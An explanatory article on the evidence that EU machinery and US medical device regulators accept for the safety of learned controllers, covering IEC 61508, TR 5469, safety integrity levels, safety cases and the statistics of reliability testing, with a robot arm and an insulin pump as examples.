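# What machinery and medical device regulators accept as evidence that learned controllers are safe

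## What is a learned controller, and who decides that it is safe?

A learned controller is software that controls a physical process, such as the movement of a machine or the dosing of a drug, and gets its behaviour from training on data. In conventional control software, a programmer writes the rules, such as one that slows a robot arm when it reaches a certain angle. In a learned controller, an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a model, usually a neural network with thousands or millions of them, until its outputs fit recorded examples or score well in simulation. Engineers can inspect every parameter and still not know what the controller will do in a situation that nobody has tested.

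Machines and medical devices can injure people, so European and American law makes manufacturers answer for the safety of these products before selling them. Much of this relies on the engineering discipline of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The discipline first dealt with hardware that wears out at random. As systems came to rely on software, engineers turned to systematic failures, which are built into the design, such as programming errors. ISO and IEC describe this shift in their technical report TR 5469, which India reissued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Engineers know a good deal about avoiding systematic failures in software that people write from a specification, but much of that knowledge does not carry over directly to software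 trained on data.

### Control, protection and design

"AI-controlled" can mean several things, which call for very different evidence. A learned control function operates the equipment, for example by moving a robot arm, while a learned safety function protects people from the equipment, for example by detecting a person and triggering a stop. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. Engineers can also use AI only as a design tool, for instance to draft the code of a stop circuit. The finished product then need not contain a trained model, and what matters is how well the engineers checked the tool's output.

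The scope of TR 5469, as published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, follows the same division. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions.

A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters no longer change once the product is on sale. The manufacturer may train a better version and ship it as an update, but each version stays as it was when the manufacturer tested it. Under continuing learning, the product keeps changing the model's parameters in use. TR 5469 warns that this undermines verification, because the behaviour drifts away from what the developers tested. Its example classification scheme allows learning during operation only where the AI has no effect on a safety function. A frozen model may still perform worse when its surroundings change, for example when a person detector was trained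 on one factory's work clothes and the factory changes them.

### A robot arm and an insulin pump

Two examples show why these distinctions matter. One is an industrial arm that picks parts from a bin a few steps away from people at a workbench. In its first version, a neural network plans the arm's motion, and a conventional laser scanner monitors the floor around it. When anyone enters the protected zone, the scanner's own circuit stops the arm, whatever the network is commanding. Even if the network plans badly and the arm drops parts or swings too fast, the scanner still stops the arm before a person who walks in can reach it, provided that the zone is deep enough to give the arm time to halt.

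In the second version, a camera replaces the scanner, and a neural network triggers the stop when it detects a person in the images. If it misses someone crouching behind a trolley, no other device will stop the robot. Both versions of the robot use AI, but only the second relies on a trained network to keep people safe.

The other example is an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and learned software turns the readings into doses. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, but going without insulin lets glucose climb and eventually becomes an emergency too. The pump is therefore harder to make safe than the arm in one respect, because stopping the arm usually makes it safe, whereas a stopped pump is safe only for a while. Conventional code can still limit the learned software, for example by capping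 each dose or suspending delivery when glucose falls. A component like this, which watches a learned controller and overrides or stops it at set limits, is called a safety monitor.

### Who decides in Europe

For most machines in the European Union, the manufacturer decides whether the machine is safe. The governing law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it repeals the older Machinery Directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the new rules. An annex lists the essential health and safety requirements, which state the results a machine must achieve. The manufacturer assembles technical documentation, carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the machine meets the requirements and attaches the CE mark. By signing, the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance. Authorities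 can demand the technical documentation for at least ten years afterwards.

Essential requirements are broad, and harmonised standards fill in the detail. European standards organisations write these standards at the request of the European Commission. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a product that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer who does not follow the standard must show by other means that the product meets those requirements.

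The regulation has two lists of machine categories that can require an outside assessor. For the stricter list, the manufacturer must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products under EU law. The notified body may examine a specimen of the design, verify a single unit, or assess the manufacturer's whole quality system. For the milder list, the manufacturer may assess its own product, but only if it follows harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover every relevant requirement for that category. For machines on neither list, the manufacturer does the assessment.

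To go on the stricter list, a category must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition. Two of these further conditions, missing standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, are highly relevant to learned software. The law can therefore require outside scrutiny because shared knowledge is lacking, as well as because of a record of accidents.

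Standards are still the weakest part of this arrangement. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) show that in April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite standards under the new regulation. The regulation's requirements for AI are also unfinished. In July 2026 the European Union instructed the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the regulation's annex, to apply by 2 August 2028. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects this change to spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Until machinery has its own AI standards, those written for the AI Act can provide the presumption of conformity.

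### Who decides in the United States

In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a medical device is safe. The FDA's *Step 3*, part of its guide to device approval, explains that the agency assigns each device to class I, II or III, with stricter controls for higher classes. Most class I devices need no review before sale. For riskier devices, the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three routes to market.

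A premarket notification, usually called a 510(k), is for a device of low to moderate risk that has a counterpart already legally on the market, called its "predicate". The manufacturer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate. A De Novo request is for a device of similar risk that has no predicate. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, including many that support or sustain life, and the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on comparison with a predicate.

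The regulatory route determines what the evidence must show. In a 510(k) submission, the maker of a learned insulin controller argues that the pump is as safe and effective as one that patients already use, called the predicate. Under premarket approval, the maker must show that the pump itself is safe and effective, without relying on a comparison. The 510(k) route is less demanding, but the average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. The FDA has also ruled out 1,758 devices as predicates since 1976, 1,477 of them since 2012.

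American law also defines what counts as evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a manufacturer may submit any evidence, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". This includes well-controlled investigations, weaker studies, well-documented case histories and reports of significant experience with a marketed device, but not isolated case reports or unsubstantiated opinion. The rule allows for laboratory and other non-clinical investigations when safety is at issue. It does not mention mathematical proof or the inspection of a trained network, so whether those could qualify is a matter of interpretation.

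The same rule requires a well-controlled investigation to use a test device that is standardised in its design and performance. A pump whose model keeps learning during a trial, and so changes from week to week, is hard to describe as standardised.

The two fields also judge safety differently. The FDA finds reasonable assurance of safety when a device's probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and the evidence must also show the absence of unreasonable risk. An insulin pump can therefore pose some risk if it prevents greater harm to its wearer. A worker beside a robot arm gets no medical benefit to weigh against the risk. In functional safety, engineers reduce the risk until it is tolerable, meaning acceptable in its context given the current state of the art.

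### What force each document has

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and US statutes and federal regulations bind both manufacturers and the FDA. Much of what engineers read day to day has less legal force.

FDA guidance sets out the agency's "current thinking". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), guidance binds neither the public nor the FDA, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the underlying law. The manufacturer then has to persuade reviewers that its alternative is as good. A current example of guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers plans for later changes to a device. The FDA authorises such a plan together with the device, and the changes it covers then need no new application.

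International standards are voluntary too, unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for how dependable a safety function must be. It affects robot makers largely through machinery standards such as IEC 62061, which adapts its approach to machines. Manufacturers have more reason to follow harmonised standards, because a product that meets them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. For machines on the milder EU list, a manufacturer that doesn't follow them also cannot assess its own product.

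A technical report ranks lower still. ISO publishes such reports to inform readers, often about the state of the art, not to set requirements. A technical specification ranks between a full standard and a technical report, and covers subjects that are still under development or on which experts cannot yet agree on a full standard. TR 5469, the most direct international treatment of AI in safety functions among the documents discussed so far, is a technical report. A manufacturer can use its methods and cite its reasoning, but following it brings no presumption of conformity.

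### Kinds of evidence

What a manufacturer puts in front of an assessor falls into a handful of kinds.

- Process records document how a team specified, built and reviewed the software, including where the training data came from. They matter because testing alone seldom finds every systematic failure, and a disciplined process makes such failures less likely.
- Tests run the controller on chosen cases and compare what it does with what it should do. A detector that finds every person in 10,000 images has shown little about people in postures the images leave out.
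- Field data come from products in use: accidents, complaints, near misses and device logs. They reflect real conditions, but they arrive after people have already faced the risk.
- Clinical trials measure what happens to patients who use a device, preferably against a comparison group. For the insulin pump they can show how often glucose falls dangerously low, though a trial of a few hundred people may miss a rare and fatal error.
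- Architecture counts as evidence when the arrangement of the parts limits the harm that any one of them can do. The laser scanner around the first robot arm is an example, since it works without any assumption about the network's behaviour.
- Proof, or formal verification, establishes mathematically that software meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. An engineer might prove that a dosing network never commands more than a fixed amount when the glucose reading is low, which leaves open whether the sensor reads correctly.
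- Inspection of internals means studying the computations inside a trained network to explain its outputs, the field known as mechanistic interpretability. It might reveal that a person detector relies on the colour of safety vests, a flaw that tests would miss if everyone in the test images wore one.

None of these demonstrates safety by itself, and the usual way to combine them is a safety case. The practice spread after industrial disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. This ties safety to a use and a place, so a safety case for an arm that sorts castings behind a workbench does not cover the same arm in a hospital pharmacy.

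American regulators began recommending safety cases for drug pumps after a run of failures. Later analyses had found that manufacturers could have corrected many of the design problems during verification and validation, according to the Federal Register notice (2014) announcing the FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). That guidance recommends including a safety case in submissions for new or modified pumps. Each case must contain a claim about the device, an argument for the claim and evidence for the argument, according to *Tired of Problems With Infusion Pumps*, published by the regulatory affairs society RAPS.

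For the insulin pump, one claim might be that a falsely high glucose reading cannot lead to a dangerous overdose. The argument could be that conventional code caps the insulin delivered in any two hours, and that the cap is low enough to keep the wearer safe. Review records and tests would support the first step, and clinical data the second. An assessor can then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking whether the cap also protects a small child.

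The robot arms show how much the choice of claim matters. For the arm with the scanner, the central claim is that the arm stops before a person can reach it. Conventional engineering can supply all the evidence for this, which concerns the scanner, the stop circuit and the braking distance. For the arm with the camera, the case must also include the claim that a neural network will recognise a person, in any posture and any light the factory allows, reliably enough for someone's life to depend on it.

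## Why does learned software not fit the usual safety standards?

Before relying on a neural network to recognise people, an engineer needs a reliability target and a method for showing that the network meets it. IEC 61508 provides both for conventional systems. Until the 1980s engineers built safety logic from electromechanical relays, and many distrusted the programmable controllers that replaced them. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists their objections: software was hard to inspect, its faults could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered them, people could change it too easily, and nobody had agreed on how to develop it. Industry responded with IEC 61508, published in 1998, with a second edition in 2010. Its software rules largely address those objections, and they assume that people write the software from a specification.

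### From a hazard to a number

Under the standard, engineers start with a hazard and risk analysis. They define the equipment under control, such as the robot arm and its drives, and list what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences. Where the design and the ordinary controls leave too much risk, they specify a safety function, such as "stop the arm when a person enters the zone", and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL). The SIL applies to that function, not to the whole robot.

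Each safety integrity level (SIL) corresponds to a range of values for a failure measure. For a function that has to act less than once a year on average, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, it is the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level in ISO 13849 |
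|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b and c |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

In an example from Lundteigen, a function with a failure probability of 0.005 falls within SIL 2 and may fail once in 200 demands. If the demand arises once a year, the function reduces the hazardous event from once a year to once every 200 years. People approach a robot arm many times a day, so the hourly column applies to the arm.

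Machine builders can choose between IEC 62061, which keeps the SILs but only up to SIL 3, and ISO 13849, which was already widely used when IEC 62061 appeared. ISO 13849 has five performance levels, a to e, also based on dangerous failures per hour. Level a covers 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, which is less strict than SIL 1, and levels b and c split the SIL 1 band at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, made level d the default for a robot's safety functions. Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is a reasonable target for the camera that stops the arm.

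The scope of IEC 62061, in IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), excludes the design of complex programmable electronic subsystems. A machine builder can fit a certified safety camera under IEC 62061, but the company that designs the camera still has to do the harder software work under IEC 61508.

### Failures with a rate and failures without one

Relay contacts wear out, and memory chips fail at random. Manufacturers collect failure rates for such parts, and engineers combine them into an hourly failure rate for the whole safety function.

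A systematic failure is different, because only a change to the design, manufacturing process or the like can remove it. Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong in a distance calculation. The program then gives the wrong answer whenever the triggering inputs occur and the right answer otherwise. The program doesn't wear out, and no catalogue lists a failure rate for it.

For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods instead of a calculated rate. Part 3, which covers software, lists techniques in tables and grades each one at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or with no recommendation for or against. The required rigour rises with the SIL, according to the 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023). At SIL 1 and 2, tests that rely on the tester's judgement can be rigorous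 enough. SIL 3 calls for objective acceptance criteria where they are available, such as measured test coverage, and SIL 4 calls for the highest rigour available, up to formal proof. The assessors must also be more independent of the project at higher SILs. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and 3, novel technology is one of the factors that favour the more independent option.

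These methods are linked to the failure rates in the table only by convention. RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, points out that a software SIL is defined as a rate of dangerous failures, whereas Part 3 recommends development methods for each level. Following the methods recommended for SIL 3 does not measure the software's failure rate. Engineers accept the convention because they have decades of experience with software written this way, but they have no comparable experience with neural networks in safety functions.

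### Where the requirements of Part 3 break down

An annex to TR 5469 assesses whether each of Part 3's techniques can apply to AI, and finds that many can. The difficulties mostly concern the trained model, starting with the first document that Part 3 requires.

**Specification.** The software safety requirements must be precise, unambiguous and testable, and they must cover every mode of operation. Such a requirement is easy to write for a laser scanner: if any measured distance is shorter than the stored boundary, open the stop circuit within a set number of milliseconds. The camera must detect every person in the zone, but nobody can define "person" in terms of pixels. Clause 9.2 of TR 5469 explains that the choice of training data and the formula that scores errors during training take the place of the specification. The requirements are then implicit in a collection of images. The annex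 gives the example of a car that must detect all pedestrians. Its developers would have to think of every case, including people in wheelchairs.

Existing standards for protective sensors can partly accommodate learned software because they break person detection into measurable steps. For example, they may require a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology produces the value. This suits a network that estimates distances, since every pixel has a correct answer. It helps less when the network must decide whether a shape under a tarpaulin is a person. The insulin pump has a similar problem, because the right dose for a given glucose reading depends on what the wearer is about to eat and do.

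**Traceability.** An assessor should be able to pick any piece of code, design item or test and trace it to a numbered safety requirement. In a neural network, no parameter belongs to any particular requirement. In conventional systems, engineers usually keep the measures against different hazards separate so that they can verify each on its own. If the camera's developers add images of crouching people to the training set, retraining also changes the parameters that recognise people carrying boxes. The annex still counts most forms of traceability as applicable, and developers can link a requirement to a set of images and a set of tests, but not to specific parameters.

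Colleagues may review code informally at SIL 1, but higher levels call for formal inspections. TR 5469 separates the general software that runs any network, such as libraries for graphics processors, from the model trained for one use. Reviewers can inspect the libraries like any other code, but the annex describes coding standards as "very difficult" to apply to the model. Reading the model's parameters one by one would not reveal errors, because no single value is right or wrong by itself. Deep networks also typically have no branching statements to count, so the annex suggests limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers to control complexity.

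**Structural coverage.** Testers of conventional software measure how many of the program's entry points, statements and branches their tests have executed. The strictest measure in the tables requires them to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Programmers write branches to handle distinct cases, so an unexecuted branch usually means an untested case. But a typical image-recognition network performs the same sequence of arithmetic on every image, so one photograph of an empty floor may execute every statement without testing whether the network can recognise people. According to the annex, coverage can apply to the code describing the model but is less informative there, and adequate coverage of the inputs can be hard to achieve. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

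**Tools.** Part 3 also covers software that engineers use to develop a safety system (IEC, 2010). The strictest class covers tools whose output can end up in the executable code or its data. This includes compilers and, on a plain reading, the software that trains a network. According to TR 5469, off-the-shelf training software such as TensorFlow is difficult to certify, but a certified engine can run the finished model. Certifying the training software would only partly solve the problem, because a training run can work exactly as designed and still produce a model that fails to detect people. Engineers can check a compiler's output against the source code, but training has no source text that describes the intended behaviour.

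**Controlled change.** Before changing conventional software, engineers analyse the impact, and afterwards they verify the changed module and any others it affects. According to the annex, all of this applies to AI too, and developers should also plan early for foreseeable changes, for instance with a protocol for changing the model. But any retraining can alter the model's response to any image, so developers have to verify the whole model again rather than just a few modules.

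TR 5469 offers questions about data in place of the missing specification and coverage. Does the data set contain every scenario from the hazard analysis? Do the test data cover all reasonable variations of each scenario, and are they numerous and diverse enough? Are the results stable when an input changes in ways a human would consider irrelevant? These questions are useful, and an assessor can check the answers. But like a written specification, the questions depend on somebody having thought of the scenario, and even a complete data set does not guarantee that training produces the intended behaviour.

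The favourable verdicts in the annex are also limited to AI elements that can already comply with existing functional safety standards, the first of the report's technology classes. The report's robotics example is a mobile platform that, much like the second robot arm, uses cameras and a neural network to trigger a protective stop. The report puts that network in the second class, so the entries marked "applicable" are not evidence that such a network complies.

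One response would be to write new tables of AI-specific measures, graded by safety integrity level (SIL). *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German project ExamAI, considers this option. The measures for a given SIL would have to be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for programmed software. Nobody yet has enough experience to say which training or testing technique belongs at which SIL.

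### The entry on artificial intelligence

Part 3 mentions AI by name in Table A.2, on software architecture, where item 5 is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that this technique is "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. *AI at work* (2021) and Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* both report that there is no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

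The entry covers only a narrow use of AI. Table A.2 lists it with error-detecting codes and fallback to reduced operation, as a way for a safety system to cope with its own faults. Part 7 describes AI that forecasts faults, corrects them or supports maintenance and supervision, using rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications". This description seems to fit older rule-based expert systems much better than a network trained on images. Braband and Schäbe argue that AI performing the control task itself is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault, so the entry does not settle whether it is acceptable.

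A manufacturer can still use a technique rated "not recommended". For the parallel hardware tables in Part 2, Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* explains that the manufacturer must then set out the rationale.

Specialists nonetheless disagree about what the 2010 edition allows. Lundteigen reads it as not permitting AI, on the grounds that a trained system cannot readily meet the standard's goals of correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Two experts from the German accident insurers' research institute, writing in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, found no usable information on AI in the standard. The disagreement makes little practical difference. A manufacturer may argue for a neural network under the second edition, but the obstacles Lundteigen names come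 from the general software requirements and would remain even if the committee deleted item 5. According to TR 5469, that item is under review for future editions. The railway software standard already lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as a separate technique, and iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a draft amendment with guidance on using it where safety is not at stake.

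### Can testing fill the gap?

If nobody can show that a network is sound by examining how it was built, engineers may still be able to measure how often it fails. A network that always gives the same output for the same image has only systematic failures, but because the images arrive unpredictably, the failures look random from the outside. Braband and Schäbe therefore propose giving the AI a share of the budget that the standard allows for random dangerous failures. Their worked example sorts objects by a single normally distributed quantity, so the error probability follows from a formula. They call the example academic because it assumes that the engineers already know the true distribution. Engineers have to test a real detector to estimate its error probability.

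Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If the test does finish without a failure, high values of λ become hard to believe, because they would have made such a clean run very unlikely. Take a as the smallest probability worth entertaining, set e^(−λT) equal to a and solve for λ:

λ ≤ −ln(a) / T, with confidence 1 − a.

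For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is 3/T. To support a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of the SIL 2 band, the camera must run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is about 340 years for one machine. A rate of 10⁻⁷ takes ten times as long. If one failure occurs during the test, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁶ takes about 4.7 million hours.

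Braband and Schäbe quote 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and say these totals are hard to accumulate in practice. Their SIL 1 figure is for the strict end of the SIL 1 band. The lenient end would require 300,000 hours.

The arithmetic holds only if the test resembles real use, the demands are independent and somebody notices every failure. A million hours in a bright hall are weak evidence for a robot that will work night shifts. Consecutive video frames are not independent. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces a million of them in about nine hours, possibly all of the same two people. Hours in which nobody approaches the arm don't test person detection. If people enter the zone ten times an hour, a rate of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour means one miss in 10 million entries, and the test needs 30 million entries without a miss. When the network overlooks a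 worker who happens to step back in time, there may be no record of the failure.

Simulation can run faster than real time and can reproduce accidents that would be too dangerous to stage in a factory. TR 5469 encourages its use but calls for evidence that the simulated results match the real world. Without that evidence, a bound on a network's failure rate calculated from simulation applies only to simulated people.

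Finally, the software must stay the same throughout. Any change to a program calls this assumption into question, but with conventional code an engineer can often argue that the change affects only one module. An engineer can't make that argument for a network. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2024) states that further training changes the model's weights and makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. The count of failure-free hours therefore goes back to zero. A manufacturer with 1,000 robots in constant use that ships a retrained model every month collects about 730,000 hours on each version. That supports a rate of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within SIL 1. The manufacturer would never reach SIL 2 this way, however many years it continued.

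Two papers from 1993 made the general case against relying on tests to show very high reliability. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, used Bayesian probability. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees T hours without a failure. The probability of surviving a further s hours is T/(T + s), so the chance of getting through another period as long as the first is only one half. The paper also examined other sources of confidence, including good engineering practice and models of how reliability grows as developers remove faults. Combining them helped, but not enough to validate the most extreme requirements.

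Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Engineers had hoped to get around the problem by combining several separately written, moderately reliable programs, which they assumed would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish this independence at such low failure rates, because showing it takes as much testing as showing the reliability itself.

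Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) concluded in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* that a single perception channel based on machine learning cannot reach SIL 3 for driverless freight trains. They proposed two independent channels and a voter that reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. If each channel missed one obstacle in a thousand, independently of the other, both would miss only one in a million. They mention two differently trained networks as an alternative. But networks trained on similar pictures may well miss the same obstacles, such as a crouching person, and then both would miss more than one in a million.

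The 1993 papers addressed requirements such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, which apply to flight controls in airliners. The rate required for the robot arm is a thousand times less strict. One prototype can't feasibly run for three million hours, but 340 machines would accumulate that many in a year. For machinery, the number of hours is therefore a smaller obstacle than the assumptions behind it.

### Prior evidence, fleets and proven in use

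Littlewood and Strigini's assessor began with no opinion, whereas a real one usually knows something about the software. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of using that knowledge without overstating it. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues set out an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only a limited belief, for example a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of belief that fits this statement. All the confidence sits exactly at ε, and all the doubt sits just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the true rate is at most p is at least

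θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)].

If p is 10⁻⁶ per hour and ε is 10⁻⁷, an assessor who is 90% sure at the outset reaches 95% after about 830,000 hours, little more than a quarter of the 3 million that the simple bound requires. An assessor who is only 50% sure needs about 3.3 million hours, slightly more than the simple bound, so moderate prior confidence does not reduce the hours needed. For conventional software, strong confidence can come from the specification, the reviews and the coverage records, which a neural network's developers have trouble producing.

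Evidence can also come from devices already in use. A hundred thousand insulin pumps in constant use accumulate about 880 million hours a year, enough on paper to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The data reflect how people actually use the device, including in conditions that test engineers did not anticipate. But the wearers bear the risk while the hours accumulate, and a dangerous overdose may go unreported if the wearer wakes up, eats something and blames the low blood sugar on the evening meal. Pumps that run the same model also share its faults, so a mistake that occurs only in a rare group of patients can go unnoticed in a very large total.

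IEC 61508 calls an argument from experience "proven in use" and accepts it as one way to justify using existing software in a safety function. The first edition of Part 7 already had an annex of statistical formulae for pre-developed software, as the contents list of BSI's *BS IEC 61508-7:2000* (2000) shows. A third edition, on which voting closed in November 2026, revises the annex with new wording and examples, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

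The 61508 Association expects auditable counts of the copies in use, so untraceable bulk licences do not count. The manufacturer also needs a database of faults, an estimate of how many went unreported, and evidence that the density of faults is falling. The new use must resemble the old one, and if the operating hours come from several versions, the manufacturer must justify quantitatively why they can be treated as one. A frozen person detector could meet the record-keeping requirements as well as any other software. Showing similarity of use is much harder, because a new factory may have different lighting, clothing and clutter, and nobody has a list of which differences matter to the network. Justifying pooled hours across retrained versions is harder still.

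A new detector also needs a way to accumulate its first operating hours. Engineers could install the camera beside the laser scanner and leave the scanner in control of the stop circuit. They would log the network's decisions without letting them affect the arm, and examine every case in which the scanner detected an intrusion and the network did not. This is a form of the back-to-back testing that TR 5469 suggests, in which a well-tested alternative supplies the expected answers. It protects workers during the trial and catches many failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. However, a scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor cannot detect a person who leans into the zone above that plane, so engineers would need another way to check the network in those cases.

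## How do the newer standards classify AI in safety functions?

Clause 6.2 of TR 5469 classifies an AI component by technology class, which is how far engineers can apply existing safety standards to it, and by usage level, which is how directly it affects a safety function. The scheme distinguishes, for example, the camera that stops the robot arm, which cannot meet all of IEC 61508's software rules, from the network that plans the arm's motion, which may not have to meet any of them. The technical report offers the scheme only as an example, but the committee revising IEC 61508 has used the technology classes to define what the next edition covers, so they may soon matter more than the contents of a technical report usually do.

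### Technology classes

A component belongs to class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. It belongs to class II if those standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods to cover the rest. It belongs to class III if the standards fall short and no known methods cover the rest.

Learned software can be in class I. Clause 8.1.2 of TR 5469 says that engineers may analyse and verify parameters after training, or extract them and turn them into ordinary engineering knowledge, and then treat the model like any other software. Suppose an insulin pump calculates doses with a formula whose four coefficients came from patient records. An engineer can plot the dose for every possible glucose reading and check the curve with a doctor. No engineer can do that for a neural network with a million parameters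 that reads the last six hours of glucose values.

One product can also contain components in different classes. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the C++ libraries that run a neural network are in class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in class II or III.

### Usage levels

There are six usage levels. The examples in the right-hand column apply the definitions to the robot arm.

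| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A network that triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A network that checks the laser scanner's window for dirt |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A language model that drafts the code of the stop circuit |
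| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model that drafts the code of a fault display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A camera that slows the arm as people approach, so that the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and too well isolated to affect it | A motion planner that conventional limits keep within a safe speed |

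The levels leave room for judgement. According to a note in TR 5469, the evaluation of a diagnostic function at A2 can depend on its importance, since some diagnostics are critical to safety and others contribute very little to it. Another note assigns level C to AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable.

### What each combination requires

The main table of the scheme combines the two grades:

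| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C, with learning only before use | Apply the existing standards | Apply the concepts of the existing standards, plus further requirements for AI | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D, where learning may continue in use | Apply the existing standards' concepts for reducing risk | The same | The same |

For class II, engineers have to put together the further requirements themselves for each usage level. Footnotes to the table in TR 5469 refer them to later clauses on risk factors, verification, protective measures and development processes, and an annex gives worked examples. This guidance is much less definite than the tables of graded techniques in IEC 61508.

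At level D, even a class III component is acceptable, because nobody relies on it for safety. Engineers need to show that the component is isolated and that the conventional safety function works, but not that the AI performs well.

The limits on learning in the left-hand column come from footnotes to the table. Clause 8.2 is milder and says engineers should consider self-changing systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C. Neither passage is binding, but an assessor who works from the table will expect a frozen model.

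### The robot arm and the insulin pump in the table

The camera that stops the arm is at level A1. Its network is in class II if an assessor follows the report's very similar example of a mobile robot platform. The camera's maker must therefore freeze the model and meet a set of AI-specific requirements in addition to the existing standards.

Although a laser scanner triggers the stop in the first version of the arm, the motion planner can still affect safety, so it may not qualify for level D. The depth of the protected zone is based on a maximum speed. If the network can command a higher speed, the arm may hit someone before it halts even if the scanner reacts perfectly, so the design also needs a conventional speed limit. If the network plans clumsily and the arm keeps dropping parts, workers will walk into the zone to pick them up, and the scanner will have to act more often. TR 5469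 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C. An engineer who wants the planner to keep learning on the factory floor has to rule out such indirect effects as well.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design for hydrogen plants in which an AI system predicts how hydrogen spreads, so that operators understand the situation better. An independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function. The paper therefore places the AI at level D and points out that this level permits online updating.

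That placement is open to challenge. If operators trust a falsely reassuring prediction and delay ventilating the room, the shutdown system will be needed more often, which would suggest level C. Clause 8.2 of TR 5469 allows either level for systems that help a human supervisor, so the paper's choice is permitted. But at level C the model would have to be frozen.

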